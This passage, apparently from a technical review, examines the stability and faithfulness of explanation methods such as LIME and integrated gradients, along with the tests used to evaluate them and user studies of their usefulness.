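The results for other kinds of data are more favourable. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) finds that LIME gives meaningful explanations of linear models and simple decision trees when the number of copies is large. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that if the model is smooth, LIME's coefficients resemble integrated gradients added up over each patch. The two techniques can therefore nearly agree on smooth models, but the shoe function has a kink, and they divide its output differently.

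### Running LIME twice

These calculations assume an unlimited number of copies. In practice, LIME draws a random sample, so running it again on the same input and model can produce a different explanation.

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times to explain a 500-tree random forest's prediction for one patient in a breast cancer dataset, using 1,000 copies each time. Each explanation listed five features, but only three appeared consistently.

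The Jaccard index measures agreement between two runs as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists of five that share three features score 3/7, or 0.43. For a neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements over 24 hours, the average index for the top five of its 600 features was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another. On average, two runs therefore shared about two of their top five features for the first patient and fewer for the second. A doctor who saw only one list could not have told that most of it depended on chance.

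A narrow kernel makes this problem worse. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) consider an image of 20 patches in which LIME keeps or replaces each patch with equal probability. Only about one copy in 50,000 keeps at least 19 patches. With LIME's default width of 0.25 for images, their formula gives a copy with one patch missing a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a copy with ten missing a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰.

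The weighted errors are then so small that the penalty for large coefficients in LIME's standard software outweighs them and pushes all the coefficients towards zero. In tests on 100 photographs, the top 20 patches from different runs had a Jaccard index of about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 copies. R² was close to zero at kernel widths of 0.25 and 0.5. A narrow kernel gave a nearly perfect fit in the shoe example, but there we had all four combinations and no penalty.

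### A stable answer for the wrong neighbourhood

More copies reduce the random error, but they do not correct a badly chosen neighbourhood. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) tested LIME on artificial data for which they knew which features determined the class. A decision tree divided the data, which had eight features, into six regions, and in each region three features determined the class. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region.

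LIME mostly selected the first three features, which the tree used to divide the data, and in several regions it missed the features that mattered locally. By default, LIME spread its copies of a point as widely as the training data, so many of them fell in other regions. With the spread made ten times smaller for one point, LIME found the three correct features. In a repeat with another type of model, gradient-boosted trees, LIME recovered much of the local signal but still selected one of the features used to divide the data.

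The usual kernel width for tables is also large. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* gives it as ¾√n for n features. If the distance counts changed features, a copy in which all n have changed still has a weight of exp(−n/(0.5625n)), or about 0.17, however many features there are. LIME's error can change sharply with the width. In the paper's measurements for one classifier of liver patients, the average error in the predicted probability was 0.047 at a width of 0.1, 0.449 at 0.3 and 0.023 at 4. An analyst who tried only one or two widths could easily have missed the large error at 0.3.

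Agreement between runs can also make an explanation look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS's risk categories and ran LIME 50 times on each of two defendants. LIME kept selecting the same five features for both, including race and age. They considered these explanations trustworthy and suggested that COMPAS probably uses demographic features too. But the forest is itself a surrogate for COMPAS. It may use race only as a stand-in for other features, an objection Rudin raised to ProPublica's model, and repeating LIME on the forest cannot rule this out.

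### When no simple model fits

Some error comes from the surrogate's form and remains even with unlimited copies and a sensible neighbourhood. In the shoe example, no weighted sum of two separate effects can reproduce all four outputs, so no kernel width will produce an explanation that covers both single and joint removals.

A poor fit may also explain why similar inputs sometimes receive different explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola studied this in 2018, and Zhang and colleagues summarise their finding: LIME's explanations can be stable for linear models, but for nonlinear ones this is not always so. Their measure, which later researchers adopted, looks for the nearby input whose explanation differs most relative to its distance:

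L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a small distance of x

φ(x) is the list of coefficients for x. If two applicants differ by 0.1 and their coefficients by 0.5, the ratio is 5.

A high ratio may result from noisy sampling or a poorly fitting surrogate. The model may also behave differently for the two inputs, in which case a faithful explanation should change. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) reports figures that separate some of these effects. On a set of handwritten digits, LIME's explanations for repeated runs on the same image had an average cosine similarity of 0.980, where 1 means that the coefficients have the same proportions. The similarity between an image's explanation and those of its two nearest neighbours was 0.654, so sampling noise cannot account for most of the difference. But the linear surrogate had an average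 R² of 0.243, so we can't assume that the difference reflects the model's behaviour.

### Copies unlike the training data

LIME also relies on the model's scores for inputs that may be unlike its training data. Suppose a classifier was trained on complete film reviews, and we explain its score for "The plot was not good". Removing "not" leaves an ordinary sentence, but removing "good" leaves "The plot was not", and removing both "plot" and "good" leaves "The was not". The classifier still scores these fragments, but nothing in its training determined what those scores should be.

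Grey patches in photographs cause a similar problem. They hide an object, but they also add flat areas and sharp edges that ordinary photographs rarely contain. The score may fall because the network relied on the hidden object or because it responds to the edges, and the coefficient combines both effects. A narrower kernel gives less weight to heavily altered copies, but it doesn't remove the problem because even a single patch adds edges.

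Most of LIME's copies are heavily altered. Tan and colleagues found that they typically lay about 0.7 times as far from the photograph as a completely black image would. Replacing half of the patches with black should give about this distance, since √0.5 is about 0.71. Using a blurred version or an average colour instead is less drastic, but it changes the comparison and therefore the explanation, as different baselines do for integrated gradients. The distance alone doesn't prove that the network's scores were unreliable, and Tan and colleagues did not test whether they were.

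Dylan Slack and co-authors showed in 2020 that whoever controls a model can make explanations of this kind look harmless.

### Making enough copies

Zhou and colleagues' method, S-LIME, keeps LIME's procedure but tests whether it has enough copies. The surrogate adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one most correlated with the part of the output it has not yet explained. S-LIME compares the two leading candidates. If their estimated correlations are ĉ₁ and ĉ₂, it accepts the first only if

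ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > Z × √(2s²/n)

Here n is the number of copies, s² measures how much the difference between the candidates varies from copy to copy, and Z depends on the confidence the analyst wants. The factor of 2 accounts for randomness in both the current run and a future rerun. If the gap is too small, the program calculates how many copies it needs and starts again. If the gap is half the required size, it needs four times as many copies.

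For the sepsis network, Zhou and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 copies instead of LIME's 1,000. The average Jaccard index for the top five features rose from 0.26 to 1.0 for the first patient and from 0.18 to 0.78 for the second. The method needs an upper limit because no number of copies can separate two equally important features. The method does not reduce the other two errors. Zhou and colleagues say they aim to control only the sampling error, and they warn that a linear model with a few features may not suit this kind of network.

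*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) presents BayesLIME, which shows users the random error by giving each coefficient a 95% interval instead of a single number. In one COMPAS example, LIME's explanations with 100 and 2,000 copies contradicted each other. BayesLIME's intervals overlapped with 100 copies, so the user could see that the most important feature was still unclear.

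The researchers checked the intervals from 100 copies against coefficients from 10,000. Across thirteen test sets, the intervals contained the later value between 91.4% and 97.2% of the time, close to the intended 95%. The method also estimates how many more copies a given precision requires:

G = 4s² / [π̄ × (W/Z)²] − S

S is the number of copies so far, s² is the surrogate's weighted squared error, π̄ is the average weight of a copy, W is the permitted margin of error and Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Halving the margin quadruples the total number of copies. For pictures of the digit 4, the estimates ranged from 200 to 20,000 copies depending on the picture and the precision, so no single default would suit them all.

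Such an interval can be narrow and still mislead. With enough copies of the shoe example, it would narrow around 0.67 at a kernel width of 1.2 and around 0.98 at a width of 0.5. The "true" value in Slack and colleagues' test is the best linear fit for the chosen kernel, so it depends on the kernel as well as the complex model. BayesLIME reports a separate uncertainty for the surrogate's poor fit, which is a useful warning but doesn't improve the fit.

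### Changing how the copies are made

Tan and colleagues' GLIME builds the kernel into the sampling. Instead of keeping each patch with probability 1/2 and then weighting the copies, one version keeps each patch with probability

1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²))

and counts all copies equally. This is the number 1/(1 + a) from the shoe example, where it was the weighted share of combinations that included the right shoes. With unlimited copies, this version gives the same explanation as LIME, so it corrects only the random error. Tan and colleagues report stable explanations from 200 to 400 copies at the default width, where LIME was still unstable with more than 2,000.

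At a width of 0.25, the printed formula keeps each patch with a probability of 0.9999999, so 400 copies of a 20-patch image would almost certainly all be identical to the original. Different runs would then agree because no patches had been removed. The experiments may have scaled the distance differently, but stability at such a narrow width is weak evidence of a good explanation.

Other versions of GLIME add small random changes to the input instead of replacing patches. They need no reference colour, and their copies stay closer to the original. But they measure the effect of small changes rather than the effect of removing features. In the shoe example, small changes around (1, 3) affect the output only through the left shoe, so the coefficients are (1, 0), whereas switching off one kind at a time gives (1, 1). *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based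 Explanations* (2021) proves that a related variant of LIME is equivalent to SmoothGrad's averaged gradients in the large-sample limit. These methods therefore share the gradient's problem with saturation, and every coefficient is zero if the output is flat throughout the neighbourhood. The analyst must still choose the size of the random changes, and the surrogate is still linear.

### More flexible surrogates

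*Beyond Linear Surrogates* changes both the sampling and the surrogate. Its method, HF-LIME, draws copies from a ball around the input, and the kernel determines how many fall at each distance. It then fits a sum of hinge functions, such as max(0, income − 30,000), which let a feature's effect change at a threshold. Products of hinges can represent interactions between features.

Over five datasets, three types of model and six kernel widths, HF-LIME's average error was 64.8% lower than LIME's. LEMON, which changes the sampling in the same way but keeps a linear surrogate, had an error 47% lower than LIME's. HF-LIME's error was 32% lower than LEMON's, so both changes helped. But the comparison favours the new sampling, because the test points came from the same ball as the copies used to fit LEMON and HF-LIME. The more flexible surrogate is also not always better. In one case with 32 features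 and the default kernel width, LIME's error was 0.985, LEMON's was 0.228 and HF-LIME's was 0.287.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use a neural decision tree. They first grow an ordinary tree on the altered copies, then replace each yes-or-no test with a gradual transition and adjust the whole tree to match the complex model more closely. The fit in this table is the average R², and the rerun score is the cosine similarity between explanations from repeated runs:

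| Dataset | Fit, linear | Fit, ordinary tree | Fit, neural tree | Rerun, linear | Rerun, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

On California Housing, the linear surrogate gave almost the same explanation every time, although it reproduced little of the model's behaviour. Replacing it with any tree gave most of the improvement in fit. On Ames Housing, however, the linear surrogate fitted best.

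On the digits, the more flexible neural tree fitted better than the linear surrogate but still missed much of the variation in the model's output, and its explanations varied more between runs. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that this variation between runs doesn't make the tree worse, because more varied explanations improve the chance of finding a faithful one. That argument is hard to accept for someone who sees only one explanation and can't tell whether it is faithful. More copies might make the explanations vary less, but the analyst must still choose the kernel width for both HF-LIME and the neural tree.

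## How faithfulness is tested, and what the tests show

An analyst can measure how closely a surrogate fits and how much its coefficients vary between runs, but neither measurement shows that the explanation identifies the features the model used. Checking that directly would require the true explanation, which nobody has for a complex model. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, for instance by measuring how far the score falls when features are missing, as Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*.

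### Deletion and insertion

In a deletion test, the researcher removes features in order of their attributions, highest first, and records the model's score after each step. If the explanation correctly identifies the features that supported the prediction, the score should fall quickly. The usual summary is the area under the curve of these scores, where lower is better. Suppose a picture has three patches and a score of 0.9. If removing them in the explanation's order takes the score to 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the area is 0.28. If another order takes it to 0.8, 0.7 and 0, the area is 0.65.

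In an insertion test, the researcher starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores the top-ranked features first. The model's score should recover quickly, so a larger area under the score curve is better. Both tests take little compute and work for any method that ranks features, including LIME.

Deletion and insertion tests use only the order of the features, so they can't settle every dispute about how much credit each feature should get. For min(x1, x2) with one left shoe and three right ones, integrated gradients gives (1, 0) and the surrogate gives (1/2, 1/2). Removing either kind of shoe first drops the output from 1 to 0, where it stays. Restoring either kind first leaves the output at 0 until the other kind is restored, so every division of the credit gets the same test result.

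The usual objection to deletion tests is that the altered pictures are unlike those the network was trained on. According to Cai and colleagues, Wang and Wang's *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations* (2024) adds the more awkward objection that a researcher can search directly for the order of removal that changes the prediction most. That order scores best on the test, but it doesn't necessarily reflect what the network used in the intact picture.

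### Retraining the network after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with the first objection by training new networks on the altered pictures, so that such pictures are no longer unfamiliar. Their test is called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by attribution.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with a constant value.
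3. Train a new network on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If the retrained network's accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels held information that it could not find elsewhere. Its accuracy is compared with that of a network trained after randomly chosen pixels were removed. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* reports that, on artificial data, the retrained models lost no accuracy until 75% of the features had been removed and removal reached the informative ones.

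On photographs, many popular methods did no better than a random ranking. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine gradients from many noisy copies of a picture, did better. Cai and colleagues repeated the test on three smaller datasets, removing 90% of the pixels, and integrated gradients did worse than random on all of them. The networks learned more from the pixels that remained when integrated gradients guided the removal than when the removal was random.

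Integrated gradients did poorly in two independent experiments on CIFAR-10. When it chose which pixels to remove in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not drop until 70% of them were gone. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) notes that the method did poorly even though it satisfies completeness and sensitivity. The 2019 experiment compared eight methods at five levels of removal with three repetitions, which required training 120 networks, and the amount of computation ruled out ImageNet.

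However, a correct explanation can fail ROAR. If a model uses only one of two identical columns, an explanation that ranks that column highest is correct, but once that column is removed, the new model learns from the other. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that accuracy might not fall until all the redundant features are removed.

ROAR also seems to favour smooth maps. In the 2021 experiment, two methods with smooth maps did slightly better than a third, InputIBA, and blurring InputIBA's maps closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurriness in both ROAR and ROAD, a related test that chooses the replacement values more carefully. Blurring a map adds no information about the network. It probably helps because a solid missing patch is harder to guess from its surroundings than scattered missing pixels are.

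### Negative attributions and a reversed test

Cai and colleagues argue that ROAR measures the wrong thing, because it scores explanations on whether they find all the information useful for the task, while an attribution is supposed to show what one particular network used.

Negative attributions make this worse. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions first, so pixels with large negative attributions stay in the picture, and many of them lie on the object. A feature can support a class and still receive a negative attribution for that class's probability. This is because networks usually convert raw class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, where raising one class's score lowers the probabilities of the others. Suppose two classes, "kite" and "eagle", both have a raw score of 0 and a probability of 0.5. A feature then raises the raw score for "kite" by 1 and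 for "eagle" by 2. The probability of "kite" falls to e/(e + e²), or 0.27, so the feature's attribution is −0.23. ROAR leaves this feature in place, and the new network can learn to recognise kites from it.

The original results fit this diagnosis. The two methods that beat random ranking, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, use variances and squares, so they produce no negative attributions. When Cai and colleagues instead ranked pixels by the absolute value of their integrated gradients attributions, accuracy in their example ended 6% lower than with random removal.

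Some researchers prefer to reverse the test by keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest, so a good explanation should preserve accuracy. The version that needs the least computation adjusts only the last layer of the original network instead of training a new one. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining and keeps the test closer to the network that the attributions describe. The table shows the area between two accuracy curves, one for removing the least important pixels first and one for removing the most important first. A larger area is better.

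| Network and images | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST digits | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0, STL10 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

Integrated gradients scores best on four of the five networks, but the test gives it some advantage by setting removed pixels to the method's own baseline value. Cai and colleagues also count its first place in favour of the new tests, because its theory would lead them to expect that result. This reasoning is circular if the question is whether the theory delivers faithful explanations. The result for digits is especially easy to obtain, because a map that simply copied a white digit on a black background would keep the strokes and discard the background, so it would probably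 score well without using any information from the network.

On Swin-T, a transformer for images, integrated gradients was almost indistinguishable from random ranking. Cai and colleagues suggest that the path may cross a long stretch where the output barely changes, or that the effects of different features may cancel along it. They illustrate the cancellation with f(x1, x2) = (x1 − x2)², the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The two features are equal all along the straight path, so both gradients are zero and both attributions are 0, although changing either feature alone would change the output.

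They propose averaging over several paths, but this would not help in their example. Raising x1 first gives attributions of (1, −1), raising x2 first gives (−1, 1), and the average is (0, 0) again. However, a version of integrated gradients with noise added along the path scored about 30 on both ImageNet networks, so the averaging evidently helps, for a reason the example doesn't explain.

### Scrambling the network

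*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a heat map depends on the network at all. The first test replaced the learned weights of an image classifier with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back block by block. A map that explains what the network learned should change as its weights are replaced. The second test trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

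Plain gradients changed in both tests, and so did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Scrambling the weights hardly changed the maps from guided backpropagation, one of the methods that discards negative signals. For integrated gradients, the result depended on how the maps were compared. In the map for a picture of a junco, the bird was still recognisable after several blocks had been scrambled, and the sizes of the attributions still ranked the pixels in a similar order. But with signs included, the rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were scrambled.

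The bird stays visible because integrated gradients multiplies each averaged gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. Take four pixels and a black baseline:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Average gradient, trained network | 0.4 | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Attribution, trained network | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Average gradient, scrambled network | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
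| Attribution, scrambled network | 0 | 0 | −0.36 | 0.50 |

The gradients are unrelated, but in both cases the two dark pixels receive zero attribution and the two bright ones stand out. If the software displays absolute values, the two maps look nearly the same. Adebayo and colleagues found this effect most prominent for images of digits, whose background pixels are zero, and warned that an analyst could mistake the map of a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one.

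The numbers from integrated gradients change, so the method does depend on the network. But much of what a person recognises in the map comes from the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues make the same point with an edge detector, whose output looks strikingly similar to some methods' maps.

### Two replies from 2021

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, repeated the scrambling with and without the multiplication. Without the multiplication, the maps of an image network looked random from the third scrambled layer onwards. Their structural similarity to the original map, a measure of how alike two pictures look, was about half as high as with the multiplication. The signed rank correlation was near zero for both versions, so a researcher using only that measure would have found nothing wrong with either.

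For text, both versions changed when the researchers scrambled the weights of BERT, a language network they used to classify sentences as positive or negative. The median similarity between old and new explanations was close to zero. BERT represents each word by many numbers, and the software adds up their attributions to get one figure per word, so the multiplication has no outline to preserve. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend looking at image maps both with and without the multiplication. That is sensible, but the version without it is an average gradient, and its values no longer add up to the change in the output.

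Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the pictures used in these checks. If a picture contains only a digit, a faithful map of a trained network should highlight the digit. A map of a random network may highlight it too, because the network responds to whatever is in the picture. The two maps then match, but this doesn't show that the method ignores the network.

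They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random network. In one, they added a rectangle or circle to images of digits, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Another used pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, highlighted the right object for each trained network, and its maps differed from those of a random network.

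The reply's experiments did not include integrated gradients and relied on judging the maps by eye. The practical problem also remains, because someone debugging an ordinary digit classifier with guided backpropagation will still see much the same map whether or not the network has learned anything. The reply does show that passing the test means only that a method is sensitive to the network, and that failing it on one set of pictures is not enough to reject the method everywhere.

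### Tests with planted answers

Yona and Greenfeld knew which object mattered because they had built the task. Other tests also rely on knowing the right answer in advance, including Ribeiro and colleagues' recall test of LIME on interpretable models.

*XAI-TRIS* (2023) tests sixteen methods, including integrated gradients and the surrogate methods LIME and SHAP, on artificial image problems. The pixels that distinguish the classes are known by design, so researchers can measure how much attribution falls on the wrong pixels. They also compare each method with maps that ignore the network, such as random maps and the output of edge detectors. Popular methods often did not perform significantly better than these maps.

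This evidence counts against both techniques, with two reservations. First, the researchers generally used default settings, including a baseline of zeros where a method needed one, and we have seen that explanations depend heavily on such settings. Second, the test compares an attribution, which describes the network, with a planted answer that describes the data. A network may use a picture's background to correct other features, as the fever model used the room's warmth. A faithful map would then highlight background pixels, which the test counts as wrong.

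### Eleven methods on three networks

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven attribution methods on ImageNet and ten collections of medical images, using three networks. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring pixels layer by layer. ViT-Base is a transformer, which divides a picture into patches and relates each patch to all the others. CLIP uses a similar transformer but was trained by matching pictures with captions. The study did not test LIME or SHAP. The tested method most similar to LIME was occlusion, which covers one small square of the picture at a time and records how far the network's confidence falls.

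Kowsar and colleagues ranked the methods on six measures and averaged the ranks. The overall positions of five methods were:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 1 | 11 | 7 |
| Plain gradient | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 8 | 9 | 5 |

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* concludes that no method is best everywhere and that people should choose one for their own type of network and image. It attributes the differences between ViT-Base and CLIP to training, because both are transformers of the same kind. However, its supplement lists a version of ViT-Base with smaller patches than CLIP's, so patch size may also contribute.

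The averages themselves need caution. One of the six measures is infidelity, which checks whether the attributions φ predict the effect of small random changes e:

infidelity = average of (e · φ − [F(x) − F(x − e)])²

Kowsar and colleagues rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before measuring it, which removes the signs and units needed to measure infidelity. For the linear model 3x1 + x2, the gradient (3, 1) predicts every change in the output exactly, but rescaling turns it into (1, 0). If x1 changes by 0.1, the rescaled map predicts a change of 0.1 instead of 0.3. The rescaling may be why the infidelity scores hardly differed between methods, although the researchers interpret this similarity as a finding about the methods.

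Two other measures are meant to track the network's confidence and its accuracy as regions reappear in a blurred picture. Their values are identical throughout the supplement's results, so one set is probably wrong. Both measures fail on the retinal and tissue images for ResNet-50, because the network assigned nearly all of those images to a single class. The supplement's average ranks for ImageNet also differ from the main article's. SmoothGrad ranks first on CLIP in the article but fifth in the supplement.

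The raw insertion and deletion scores for ImageNet avoid these problems:

| Method | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ViT-Base | Insertion, CLIP | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, ViT-Base | Deletion, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.187 | 0.257 | 0.173 | 0.086 | 0.163 | 0.093 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.320 | 0.404 | 0.298 | 0.055 | 0.143 | 0.068 |
| Guided IG | 0.279 | 0.390 | 0.307 | 0.038 | 0.068 | 0.065 |
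| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.525 | 0.384 | 0.165 | 0.138 | 0.248 |
| Occlusion | 0.248 | 0.354 | 0.289 | 0.073 | 0.192 | 0.145 |

A method's ranking here depends more on the test than on the network. Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of all eleven methods on ResNet-50 and ViT-Base and the second best on CLIP. Guided IG did equally well on deletion, where Grad-CAM had the worst score on ResNet-50. Grad-CAM's coarse maps bring back the whole object at once, which quickly restores the network's confidence, but they also include many irrelevant pixels.

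Ranking the methods by stability gave yet another order. Kowsar and colleagues measured how much each map changed when they altered the picture slightly. Occlusion's maps did not change at all on ResNet-50, but on CLIP they changed more than those of any other method except SmoothGrad. Methods whose maps predicted the network's behaviour well were not always the stable ones, though the problem with infidelity weakens that comparison.

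### Changing the network instead of the method

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, kept the attribution methods fixed and changed how the network learned. In adversarial training, a program alters each training picture slightly so as to raise the network's error, and the network learns to give the right answer anyway. For integrated gradients, the results with ordinary and adversarial training were:

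| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on normal pictures | 89.9% → 79.9% | 90.9% → 80.5% | 96.3% → 70.8% |
| Concentration on few pixels (higher is better) | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.61 → 0.71 | 0.63 → 0.66 |
| Instability relative to output (lower is better) | 7.26 → 9.19 | 4.25 → 4.48 | 5.56 → 5.60 |
| ROAD faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.32 → 0.31 | 0.42 → 0.49 | 0.33 → 0.40 |

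The maps became more concentrated and changed less when the researchers added noise to the pictures. But they became less stable relative to the network's output, meaning that a map could change noticeably while the output hardly changed. This may partly be arithmetic, because adversarial training makes the output steadier, so the same change in the map looks larger by comparison.

Bhusal and colleagues reduced the instability by adding a block that blurs the signals inside the network. In a survey, 65 graduate students rated plain-gradient maps from these networks as more informative and trustworthy than maps from the other two kinds of network. These ratings are evidence that the maps are plausible to people, but they don't show whether the maps are faithful to the network.

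The improved ROAD scores on two datasets are for a different network, so they don't show that the original network has been explained better. On ImageNette, the network with the clearer map is wrong about 29% of the time, compared with 4% for the original. A developer who can choose how to train may accept more errors for a clearer map, but an auditor who receives a finished model doesn't have that choice.

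### Claims that hold up under several tests

The best-supported claim is that a recognisable object in a heat map is poor evidence about the network. Scrambling the network's weights leaves the object visible, removing the multiplication by the input makes it fade, and edge detectors produce similar pictures without a network. Yona and Greenfeld's reply explains why such an outline may sometimes be correct, but it gives the viewer no way to tell when it is.

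There is also consistent evidence that integrated gradients finds influential pixels better than the plain gradient does. It scored better on insertion and deletion for all three of Kowsar and colleagues' ImageNet networks, on ROAD for all three of Bhusal and colleagues' datasets, and in all five of Cai and colleagues' reversed tests. A weakness of all these tests is that they replace pixels with something artificial. They also measure what happens when features are absent, which is close to what integrated gradients was designed to describe. Bilodeau and colleagues found that integrated gradients performed close to chance on tasks about small changes near the input.

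A good result on one network is weak evidence about another. Cai and colleagues found this for integrated gradients on ResNet-50 and Swin-T. Their test was quite different from Kowsar and colleagues' averages, so the claim doesn't depend on those flawed averages. There is less evidence about surrogates. LIME recovers the right words from models that people can read, but the retraining and scrambling experiments and the 2026 benchmark did not include it, and *XAI-TRIS* gives little reason to assume it would have done better.

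## Whether the explanations help people find faults

An explanation is useful to a developer or a doctor only if it changes what they notice or decide. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to test LIME on people. The classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

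Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw a classifier's predictions for ten photographs. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw LIME's explanations for the same ten photographs and answered the questions again.

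| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible reason | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the fault was easy to find. Both of the model's mistakes suggested that it was relying on snow, and 12 students had thought of snow before seeing any explanation. The experiment also had no group that answered twice without seeing explanations, so we can't tell how much a second look alone would have helped.

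*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) again used photographs of wolves and huskies, this time with a comparison group that saw no explanations. Participants studied examples and then predicted the classifier's answers for new photographs. Half of those answers were wrong, according to Mucsányi and colleagues, so nobody could do well simply by naming the animal. People who saw maps from Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad did significantly better than the comparison group. Integrated gradients was not among the methods with a significant benefit, although *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that every method had some positive effect.

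On a second task, classifying leaves, integrated gradients helped significantly, as did SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, which had been one of the worst methods for the wolves. On a third task, understanding a network's failures on ImageNet photographs, no method helped.

### Choosing and repairing a text classifier

The other human experiments in the LIME paper used the classifier that sorts messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". Ribeiro and colleagues made a second version by removing many of the words that would not be useful elsewhere, such as those from message headers. They then tested both versions on new web pages about the two subjects:

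| | Original | Cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on messages from the same source | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| Accuracy on new web pages | 57.3% | 69.0% |

Half the web pages belonged to each class, so the original classifier did only slightly better on them than random guessing. A developer who looked only at the usual test accuracy would have released it.

Crowd workers who were not machine learning experts saw explanations from both versions side by side, with six words for each of six documents, and chose which version would do better in the real world. Each setting had 100 workers, and in every setting they were good at picking the cleaned version. They did best with LIME and submodular pick. But a simpler method that removes influential words one at a time also worked, so much of the benefit may have come simply from showing people the words.

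In another experiment, crowd workers repaired the original classifier by marking words to delete. Ten people each produced a new version. Five more people then worked on each of those versions, and another five on each of the results, so the third round produced 250 classifiers. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. The repaired classifiers were clearly more accurate on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

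This is better evidence than the husky study because the outcome was a more accurate classifier, not an opinion. But the result depended on features that anyone can judge. A crowd worker knows that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, but would not know whether a particular blood test should matter for sepsis.

### Predicting what a model will do

Finding a fault usually requires some idea of how the model will behave on other inputs. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics to predict the outputs of two neural networks. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

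In one test, students studied 16 examples with the network's answers and predicted its answers for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the other test, they saw an input and the network's answer, and predicted its answer for an edited version of the input, first without an explanation and then with one. The network's answers were right and wrong equally often, so students gained no advantage by assuming it was right.

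The students gave 2,166 responses. Before seeing explanations, they were right about 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for the census data. The table shows the change in percentage points, with 95% margins of error:

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Four methods combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

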